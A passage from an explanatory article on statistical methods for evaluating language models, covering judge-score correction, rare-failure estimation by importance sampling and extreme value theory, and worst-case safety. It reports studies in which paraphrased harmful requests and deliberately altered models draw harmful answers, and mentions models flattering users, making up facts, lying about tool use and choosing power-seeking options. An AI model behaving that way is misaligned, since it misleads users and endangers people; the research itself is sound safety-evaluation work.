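The plain correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's scores a weight λ:

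F̂(x) = (share of rated answers with H ≤ x) + λ × (share of all answers with J ≤ x − share of rated answers with J ≤ x)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 uses the human ratings alone. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of scores agree at x. In the example, people scored 30 of the 500 rated answers at or below 60, and the judge scored 45 there. If 25 answers are in both groups, the standard error of the share at or below 60 is about 1.1 percentage points with human ratings alone, 1.0 with the plain correction and 0.8 with the best λ (about 0.54). Compared with using human ratings alone, the best λ reduces the standard error by as much as collecting 70% more human ratings would.

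The gain nearly disappears for the rare failures described above. False alarms outnumber real failures there by about ten to one, so the plain correction has a standard error about three times that of the human ratings alone. The best λ is about 0.08, which counts each flag as 8% of a failure. Even with that weight, the judge's scores improve precision only as much as about 8% more human ratings would. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail outcomes in large samples, no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight without further assumptions. An evaluator who wants more precision has to change which answers people rate or use additional information about those answers.

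The corrected quantile is a quantile of human ratings, which also contain errors. If human ratings in the first example had an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, a perfect correction would give a 1% quantile of −2.43 rather than the true −2.33. Averaging several people's ratings of each answer would bring the corrected quantile closer to the true value.

### The estimator of Hirata and colleagues

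Hirata and colleagues extend this idea to comparisons between two models and add information about the prompts. Each prompt goes to one of the models at random. For each model and each cutpoint x, the method makes two predictions of the chance that people would rate that model's answer at or below x. One, μ, uses only what is known about the prompt, such as its length. The other, ν, also uses the judge's score. The predictions for each answer come from regressions fitted to human ratings of other answers.

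For a given model, each prompt then contributes

Ψ(x) = μ(x) + (W/π) × (ν(x) − μ(x)) + (WR/(πρ)) × (H(x) − ν(x))

W is 1 if this model answered the prompt and 0 if the other model did. R is 1 if people rated the answer and 0 otherwise. H(x) is 1 if the human rating is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The chance that the prompt went to this model is π, and the chance that people rated the answer is ρ. The average of Ψ(x) over all prompts estimates the share of the model's answers at or below x. Subtracting one model's average from the other's gives the cutpoint difference.

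Suppose π is 1/2 and people rate 200 of 695 answers. Based on the prompt alone, the predicted chance of a low rating for one answer is 10%, but the judge gives the answer a poor score, which raises the prediction to 30%. If nobody rates the answer, it contributes 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.50. If people rate it, the prediction error enters with a weight of 6.95, so the contribution is 5.4 for a low rating and −1.6 for a higher one. These two numbers are not probabilities, but if the 30% prediction is correct, the contributions of rated answers also average 0.50. If it is wrong, the human ratings correct the error on average.

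Because the judge's score is only an input to a prediction, it doesn't have to be on the same scale as the human ratings. In one of the paper's applications, an LLM scored wine descriptions from 1 to 5, and those scores helped estimate how many wines professional reviewers had rated at or below 85 points.

The method rests on three main assumptions:

1. The prompts are independent, and the choice of model for each prompt is random, or at least unrelated to how good the answers would be once the prompt information is taken into account. Each model must have some chance of receiving every prompt.
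2. The judge scores every answer. The choice of which answers people rate may depend on the prompt, the model and the judge's score, but not on the human rating itself in any other way. Every answer must have a chance of being rated that stays above some fixed minimum.
3. The predictions improve quickly enough as the data grow. This matters less when the evaluator sets π and ρ by design, since poor predictions then reduce precision without causing bias.

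None of these requires the judge to be accurate. Compared with a method that uses the prompt information but not the judge's scores, the variance falls by

(1/n) × Σ (1/π) × ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × average of (ν − μ)²

where n is the number of prompts, the sum runs over the two models, and π and ρ are constant. The judge helps only as far as its scores change the predictions. That is rarely very far when failures are rare and most flags are false alarms.

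Hirata and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated experiments with 2,000 prompts each, where people rated about 400 answers on a five-grade scale. Its mean squared error was 30% to 45% lower than with the human ratings alone, depending on the cutpoint, and 9% to 23% lower than with PPI++ applied to the judge's raw scores. At individual cutpoints, its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. Intervals based on the judge alone contained it only 7.6% of the time at the worst cutpoint. The plain correction was less accurate than the human ratings alone at one or more cutpoints.

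The lowest grade in these simulations made up 10% to 11% of each model's answers, so the simulations provide little evidence about a 1% or 5% tail. Even at that grade, the standard error of the difference was about 2.6 percentage points. The simultaneous bands were slightly too narrow when the outcomes were continuous, with 93.8% coverage instead of 95%. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to errors in the fitted predictions and does not establish how many human ratings are enough for reliable bands.

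The main test on real models was the comparison of Mistral and Mixtral described earlier, in which GPT-4 Turbo judged responses to prompts from the BiGGen Bench benchmark. With 200 human ratings, the test found no clear difference between the models at any cutpoint. The estimated difference at the lowest cutpoint was 2.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the evaluator would need about 22 times as much data, including about 4,400 human ratings.

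People had in fact rated both models' answers to all 695 prompts, so Hirata and colleagues could check the methods against the full set of ratings. They repeated the experiment 500 times, each time choosing new answers and a new set of 200 ratings. The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Method | Rated 1 | Rated 2 or lower | Rated 3 or lower | Rated 4 or lower |
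|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Plain correction | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| PPI++ with raw judge scores | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Hirata and colleagues | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Judge alone | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The new estimator did about as well as PPI++, and the uncorrected judge had the smallest error at every cutpoint. With only 200 human ratings, the random error in the correction was larger than the bias it removed. Judge errors that affected both models equally also cancelled in the difference. But at the highest cutpoint, the judge was off by about 5 points on average, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 57% of the time. More judging would narrow those intervals without moving them closer to the truth. This benchmark also makes the judge look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the benchmark's creators selected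 the human raters partly for their agreement with an earlier version of GPT-4.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, by contrast, the judge's errors differed so much between the two models that they reversed the result. An evaluator needs some human ratings of both models' answers to tell which situation applies. A small human-rated sample can reveal a badly biased judge, even if it is too small to improve on a good judge.

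### Spending human ratings at the tail

Most of the ratings in a random subsample go to answers that are nowhere near failing. The evaluator can instead have people rate all the lowest-judged answers and a random sample of the rest. Suppose that, out of 10,000 answers, people rate the 100 with the lowest judge scores and 200 of the other 9,900. Each of those 200 then represents 49.5 answers:

failure rate = (failures among the 100 + 49.5 × failures among the 200) / 10,000

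If 10 of the 10,000 answers are failures and nine of them are among the lowest-judged 100, people will find all nine. The sample of 200 will miss the tenth 98% of the time, and the estimate will be 0.09%. The other 2% of the time, the sample will include it, and the estimate will be 0.59%. A single failure that the judge missed can therefore move the estimate by about 0.5 percentage points, five times the true rate of 0.1%. The estimate is still correct on average, and its standard error is 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for 300 ratings of randomly chosen answers. A random sample would need about 2,100 ratings to match that standard error.

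This precision depends on the judge missing very few failures. If it had missed ten instead of one, the true failure rate would be 0.19%, but there would be an 82% chance that none of the ten appeared among the 200. With no failures found in the random part, the estimate would again be 0.09% and the usual standard error would be zero. It is more honest to report an upper limit. When people find no failures in 200 answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate among the remaining answers is 1.5%, or nearly 150 missed failures.

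A middle layer can help if overlooked failures tend to have fairly low judge scores. People could rate the lowest 100 answers, 100 of the next 1,000 and 100 of the other 8,900. A failure found in the middle layer would then move the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, while one found in the top layer would move it by 0.9. The evaluator has to choose the layers, and the chance that an answer in each layer is rated, before seeing any human ratings.

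To estimate a quantile from the two-layer design, the evaluator sorts the 300 human ratings, gives each a weight of 1 or 49.5, and adds up the weights from the bottom until they reach p × 10,000. For the 1% quantile, the total has to reach 100, and two low ratings from the random part add 99. With judge noise as large as in the first example, only about 53 of the true worst 100 answers would be among the judge's lowest 100. People would have to rate roughly the judge's lowest 600 to include 95 of them. A design that works for rare, obvious failures may therefore work poorly for the 1% quantile of a graded score.

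Hirata and colleagues' method allows targeted rating, with ρ set to 1 for the lowest-judged answers and about 2% for the rest, but it doesn't prevent the jumps. If the judge scored a failed answer highly, ν is close to zero, so the failure still counts at almost its full weight. Their simulation of score-dependent rating was also less extreme, with each answer's chance of being rated between 5% and 35%. Rating only the lowest-judged answers would break the second assumption, because the other answers would have no chance of being rated. The failures people found would then give only a minimum for the total.

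An evaluator comparing two models should select each model's lowest-judged answers separately. Taking the lowest 200 from both models combined would use most of the ratings on the model the judge scores lower. The evaluator could then find most of the other model's failures, including those the judge overlooked, only through the small random sample.

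## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Human ratings can correct the scores of answers an evaluator has collected, but the worst answers users will see are usually missing from the sample. The worst of a million answers typically lies near the 0.00007% quantile, because there is an even chance that at least one of them falls below that point. An evaluator would need more than four million answers for the lowest score to be a 95% lower bound on that quantile, so a few thousand scores provide almost no information about it.

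*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per answer would be expected about 2,500 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures. If none of 3,000 answers fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.1%, which would still allow 2.5 million failures a day at ChatGPT's volume.

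Extending a fitted curve beyond the sample does not account for rare failures that have a separate cause. If the invented models' scores followed their normal curves even at the lowest scores, the worst of a million answers would typically score about 46 for model A and 14 for model B. But suppose one in 100,000 of A's answers scores 0 for some unrelated reason. A million answers would contain about ten of these failures, but a sample of 3,000 would miss them all 97% of the time, so an evaluator who wants to find them has to make them happen more often.

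### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each answer x gets a weight:

w(x) = P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

A language model assigns a probability to each next word, so an evaluator with access to both models can multiply these probabilities along the answer to get its probability under each. The estimate from k answers is

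estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose that for some prompt, the original model fails on one answer in 10,000 and the altered model fails on one in five. If the alteration makes every failure 2,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/2,000. We would expect 100 failures in 500 answers from the altered model, and the estimate would then be 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 9% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers for the same precision, and 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures 95% of the time.

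### Harmful answers from apparently safe models

Angell and colleagues first used ordinary sampling to show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They drew 10,000 answers to each request and used an automatic judge to identify the harmful ones. For comparison, they also generated a single answer by choosing the most likely word at every step.

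| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The order of the models can depend on the number of answers sampled per request. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers per request, Llama had given one to more requests. This can happen when one model has more requests on which it fails fairly often and the other has more on which it fails rarely.

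The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. Such mistakes can't explain the whole result, because the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common for every model and request, they could account for at most about 18% of requests for any other model. However, as noted earlier, a judge's error rates can differ between models.

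Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, which Angell and colleagues tested on 20 leading questions each. It helped most when the fault was rare. The reduction in samples was far smaller than in the invented example, where the altered model amplified every failure equally.

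The estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers are rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and a request with a true probability of one in 10,000 would produce none 37% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about accuracy for probabilities below one in 10,000, although some of the reported estimates are as small as 5 in a trillion.

Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst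 paraphrases drew harmful answers more often. This check used 100 of the requests, with 100 answers sampled for each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle the same request in practice. Angell and colleagues suggest using estimates for many prompts to predict the worst of n new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, then

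P(at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The risk predicted from a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases accurately matched the risk on the other 70%. The test was fairly easy, though, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The formula also predicts no risk above the highest failure probability in the evaluation set.

### How importance sampling can go wrong

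An altered model may fail often but rarely in some of the ways the original does. Suppose the original has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.005%. The altered model produces the first kind 20% of the time and the second only 0.001% of the time. The weights are 0.00025 for the first kind and 5 for the second. In 99.5% of samples of 500 answers, the second kind doesn't appear, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining 0.5%, a single answer of the second kind raises the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true value.

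Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

Var(p̂) = (p²/k) × ((1 − r)/r + c/r)

Here p is the true failure probability, p̂ is its estimate, r is the altered model's failure rate, and c measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different failures. In the first example, c is zero and the large bracket equals 4, compared with about 10,000 for ordinary sampling. In the second, c is about 5,000 and the bracket is about 25,000, so the estimate is less precise than one from ordinary sampling, even though the altered model fails 2,000 times as often.

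The evaluator may not notice, because c is hard to estimate from the same sample. If the second kind of failure never appears, all the observed failures have the same weight and the estimate looks very precise. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator can't tell from the observed weights whether the altered model covers failures nobody has seen.

Their own method did well on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on two small models. For one family of events, defined by particular tokens (words or parts of words) appearing in the output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, even counting the work of preparing the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events that rare on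 the smaller model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of two.

Liu, Didier and colleagues retested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples for each of three harmful requests. The method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. However, on the first two requests the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original did, so the results may reflect how they set up the method for these requests. Ordinary sampling would have worked well on those two requests, where the original model's failure probability was about 3% to 4%.

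One proposed alternative samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to fail. It then copies answers from the groups that seem most likely to fail and drops some from the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If 5 of 100 unfinished answers seem likely to fail, the method might continue 50 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.1% instead of 1%. The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor, but good grouping makes it more precise. On a small story-writing model with a failure probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

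With this approach, the samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. In one experiment, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity level that counted as a failure and reused the old samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method grew from 3% to 58%, because an altered model aimed at the old failures rarely produced the newly included ones. Two of the four versions of the alternative stayed within about 4% of the reference throughout, and the other two within about 15%. Being able to reuse samples matters for quantiles, because finding the score that cuts off the worst millionth of answers requires estimating the share of answers at or below several scores.

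An estimate of zero can also mislead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a different problem, in which the inputs are random and the model always gives its most likely next token. For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, some methods returned zero because their search never found an input that triggered the event. Another method tended to overestimate. It could still score better than a less biased method when underestimates were penalised heavily, but the less biased method did better when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were roughly equal. For a potentially catastrophic failure, an evaluator may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

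Importance sampling for a single prompt doesn't help find dangerous prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 makes a model fail 1% of the time and the rest are safe, the overall failure probability is one in a million. An evaluator who studies 1,000 random prompts will find no dangerous prompts about 90% of the time, however precisely they estimate each prompt's failure probability.

### Extrapolating the tail

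Extreme value theory uses the lowest observed scores to predict lower ones. The evaluator chooses a low threshold u, such as the 5% quantile, and measures how far each score below it falls short. For a wide range of distributions, the shortfalls approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if the threshold is low enough:

P(u − S > y, given S < u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of the shortfalls, and the tail index ξ describes how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and extremely low scores are much more common than under the exponential curve. If ξ is negative, no score can fall more than σ/|ξ| below the threshold.

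If a share pᵤ of answers falls below the threshold, the estimated quantile at a smaller share p is

Q(p) ≈ u − (σ/ξ) × ((pᵤ/p)^ξ − 1)

or u − σ ln(pᵤ/p) when ξ is zero. For an invented model with 5% of its scores below 60 and a scale of 4, this gives:

| Tail index | 1% quantile | 0.1% quantile | 0.0001% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 33.6 |
| 0 | 53.6 | 44.4 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 53.0 | 40.8 | −18.0 |

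The 1% quantile hardly depends on the tail index, but the one-in-a-million quantile depends on it so strongly that the bottom row of the table gives an impossible score. The standard error of the estimated tail index is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores below the threshold. With 2,000 answers and a 5% threshold, m is 100. The standard error is then about 0.1 when the index is near zero, so the indices in neighbouring rows differ by only about one standard error.

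*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains why choosing a threshold is difficult, using losses rather than scores. A less extreme threshold leaves more data to fit, but the generalized Pareto curve may not describe the tail well from that point. The paper also notes that a tail average is finite only if the tail index is below 1. This can matter for unbounded measures such as financial losses, but not for scores on a 0–100 scale.

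A good fit near the threshold doesn't guarantee accurate predictions further out. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) makes this point about extreme rainfall in climate simulations. Language models may be a harder case, because their worst answers can come from a different kind of failure than their other low-scoring answers. A curve fitted to A's ordinary low scores would not predict that one answer in 100,000 scores 0.

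### Forecasting failures among many more prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict the riskiest of many prompts from a small evaluation set. They began with each prompt's failure probability p, since this gives useful information even if none of the sampled answers fails. They then transformed it into

ψ = −log(−log p)

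so that a higher ψ means a riskier prompt. They took the ten riskiest prompts in the evaluation set and fitted a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

This corresponds to a tail index of zero for ψ. Extending the line gives the failure probability that one prompt in n should exceed, which is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

For example, suppose the line gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at the riskiest 1% of prompts and 10⁻⁴ at the riskiest 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the riskiest 0.01% and about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the riskiest 0.001%.

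In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

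The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the ψ scores. Since most forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than three orders on average. The forecasts were too low, and so would have given false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

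They also predicted the chance of getting at least one harmful output from n prompts, each answered once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the predictions were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to actual use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether they contained a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In some tests, no evaluation prompt succeeded more than half the time, but at least one of the later prompts did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those tests. Another experiment covered undesirable choices, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions under many system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The average error was only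 0.05 on the probability scale.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The fitted line has to stay straight out to the number of prompts being forecast, and the evaluation set has to include the kinds of prompts that turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a set of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none, while 90,000 prompts will contain about nine. The forecast may then be far too low. In one of the paper's tests on natural prompts, the highest scores lay above the fitted line.

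Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions, or when attackers adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but had no data to check this.

### Why tail shape is hard to measure

The forecasts assume a tail index of zero. An evaluator might instead estimate the index for each model and use it to compare them, since two models with the same mean and tail average could still differ in how quickly their worst scores become rare. Zhou (2026) tested this idea in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* on four open-weight models, using 30,000 prompts for each and an automatic toxicity classifier. Higher scores mean more toxic text, so the worst scores are in the upper tail.

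Zhou set five conditions that a comparison has to meet:

1. The two models' mean scores are practically equal. The 95% interval for the difference has to lie within 0.10 of zero, after a transformation described below.
2. Their averages over the most toxic tenth of answers are also practically equal, within 0.20.
3. Each model has enough scores beyond the threshold, with a minimum of 500.
4. A statistical test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
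5. Neither model's estimated tail index changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

Even then, Zhou accepts a difference in tail shape only if it is larger than 0.10 and the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap.

The sample sizes come from the standard error of the tail index. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δξ with an ordinary 5% test, each model needs at least

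m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δξ²

scores beyond the threshold. Zhou gives these figures for a tail index near zero and a threshold that 5% of answers exceed:

| Difference in tail index | Scores beyond the threshold, per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

For tail indices near 1, the requirement is four times as large. Zhou's rule is also stricter than an ordinary test. In simulations with about 1,500 scores beyond the threshold, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials, but one of 0.10 in fewer than half.

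A pilot study showed why the third condition matters. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy that had random noise added to its internal representation of the input. With 2,000 prompts, the estimated tail indices were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the generalized Pareto distribution passed the test of fit. But the pilot had only 100 scores beyond the threshold for each version, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, roughly as large as the difference itself. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

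Even the larger sample gave misleading results, because the toxicity scores can't exceed 1. At the 5% threshold, the four estimated indices ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails that go on indefinitely, and a score with a maximum can't have such a tail. The test of fit also rejected the distribution for three of the models. The scores of clearly toxic answers were piling up near 1. For Mistral-Nemo, the estimated index fell from 1.21 at the 5% threshold to −1.01 at the 1% threshold. Zhou then transformed the scores with log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches out scores near 0 and 1. At the 1% threshold, the transformed scores fitted the distribution for all four models, with tail indices between −0.18 and 0.

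Trying several thresholds produced another false positive. At the 3% threshold, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to differ by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. Qwen's estimate varied so much across thresholds that the result failed the fifth condition.

None of the six pairs of models showed a reliable difference in tail shape, but this is weak evidence that no difference exists. At the 1% threshold used for the final comparison, only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had practically equal means and tail averages, and their indices differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10. That threshold also leaves only about 300 scores per model, fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500. Zhou concludes only that the study found no sufficiently large difference, and has not yet shown that the five conditions can detect a genuine difference in real data.

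Zhou also scored the same answers by how improbable another language model found the text. These scores have no upper limit, but the generalized Pareto distribution still didn't fit them. The extreme scores came from code, website boilerplate and other unusual text. Harmful answers may also be a mixture of different kinds of failure, in which case a single curve is unlikely to describe them well.

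These problems affect estimates of the tail's shape more than estimates of low quantiles. A 1% quantile from 30,000 answers has about 300 scores below it, and its confidence interval can be computed from order statistics without a tail index. The transformation that removed the false heavy tails also keeps the answers in order, so it can't change which model is ahead at a quantile. Tail averages don't require a tail index either, and Zhou recommends them over tail shape for this kind of data.

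The doubts do apply to a one-in-a-million quantile extrapolated from a few thousand scores. Setting the tail index to zero, as Jones and colleagues do, avoids the noise in estimating it but adds an assumption that may be wrong. An evaluator who extrapolates should hold back some data to test the forecast, as they did, and report how much the answer changes with other plausible values of the index. In the invented example, the estimated score ranges from a mediocre 34 to the bottom of the scale as the index varies between −0.1 and 0.1.

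## What a low quantile says about worst-case safety

A low quantile shows how often a model gives bad answers to one population of prompts, but worst-case safety depends on the worst answer anyone could get, including people who search for it. A model can therefore have a better low quantile than another model and still be capable of a worse answer. Collecting more answers to the same kinds of prompts doesn't solve this, because an attacker may use other kinds.

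### A frequency and a minimum

Write w(r) for how often prompt r occurs in the prompt distribution. The share of answers scoring at or below x is

F(x) = Σ w(r) × P(S ≤ x, given r)

where the sum runs over all prompts. Each prompt counts in proportion to its frequency, in F(x) and so in every quantile. In the worst case, frequency plays no part:

W = the lowest score of any answer the model could give to any prompt

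Taken literally, W is not much use. A model that picks its words partly at random gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so nearly all models have the same minimum. A more practical measure is the highest failure probability that a determined user could find:

M(x) = the maximum of P(S ≤ x, given r) over all prompts r

Suppose model C has a 2% chance of giving a careless answer that scores 40, whatever the prompt, and otherwise scores 80. Model D scores 80 on every prompt except those with one odd phrasing, which make up one prompt in ten million and always produce an answer that scores 0. The 1% quantile is 40 for C and 80 for D, but the lowest score is 40 for C and 0 for D. Anyone who discovers the phrasing can get an answer that scores 0 every time, and if they post the phrasing online, it will soon appear in more than one prompt in ten million.

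A low quantile does give some protection against limited changes in what users send. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common as before, failures can become at most k times as common, so the new quantile Q′ satisfies

Q′(p) ≥ Q(p/k)

For example, model B's 1% quantile is 44.1, so its 5% quantile will be at least 44.1 under any new mix of prompts in which no prompt is more than five times as common as before. This bound is useful when users' habits drift, but not against an attacker who sends D only the odd phrasing, which makes that prompt ten million times as common.

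Red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model fail, is closer to a test of the worst case. If the search finds a failure, the worst case is at least that bad, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is safe. Eshra and colleagues point out that red teaming also doesn't measure how likely the failure is on prompts chosen independently of the search.

### How much the choice of prompts matters

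Eshra and colleagues developed RareTrap to estimate the probability of severe behaviour under an explicit prompt distribution. It builds each prompt from 200 random numbers, which determine 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, where tokens are represented as vectors. The token nearest each point goes into the prompt. This procedure doesn't ensure that the prompts are meaningful, but it gives each one a definite probability.

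RareTrap then works through increasingly severe levels. In a search for overlong answers, it starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that drew the longest answers. It makes small changes to the numbers behind those prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is still long enough to have been in the top tenth. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it keeps the top 100 and repeats the process. Each completed level covers a tenth of the probability of the one before, so

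estimated probability = 0.1^(number of completed levels) × share of the last sample that fails

For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, 10% of answers were longer than about 640 tokens and 1% were longer than about 1,270. Of the sampled answers above 1,270 tokens, 93% reached the failure threshold of 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%, and the estimate took 2,800 answers.

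The study covers two behaviours, overlong answers and extreme repetition. Both waste computing power, but neither is harmful content, so the results don't show, for example, how likely a model is to help with a crime. The table gives the estimated probability of an overlong answer for five of the ten open-weight models, first with each model as its own surrogate and then with Qwen3-0.6B as a shared surrogate.

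| Model | Own surrogate | Shared surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60, which Eshra and colleagues describe as up to two orders of magnitude. It can also reverse a comparison between models. Nemotron looks 29 times as likely as Mistral to produce an overlong answer when each model gets prompts from its own surrogate, but a tenth as likely when both get the same prompts. Eshra and colleagues stress that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured, so neither set of estimates gives the models' true failure rates.

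They also tested two proprietary models for overlong answers, both at a high reasoning setting, using the shared surrogate. The probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user would have seen no text. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, which explains part of the gap. Among prompts that passed the filter, Claude's rate would be about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

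Eshra and colleagues found that RareTrap's estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where they compared the two. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases covered, and they say the results do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in real use.

### Rates on realistic conversations

An evaluator needs prompts like those of ordinary users to estimate how often they will see a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations with earlier models. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An LLM judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools. After the new model's release, they had the same judge check its real replies to see how accurate their forecasts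 had been.

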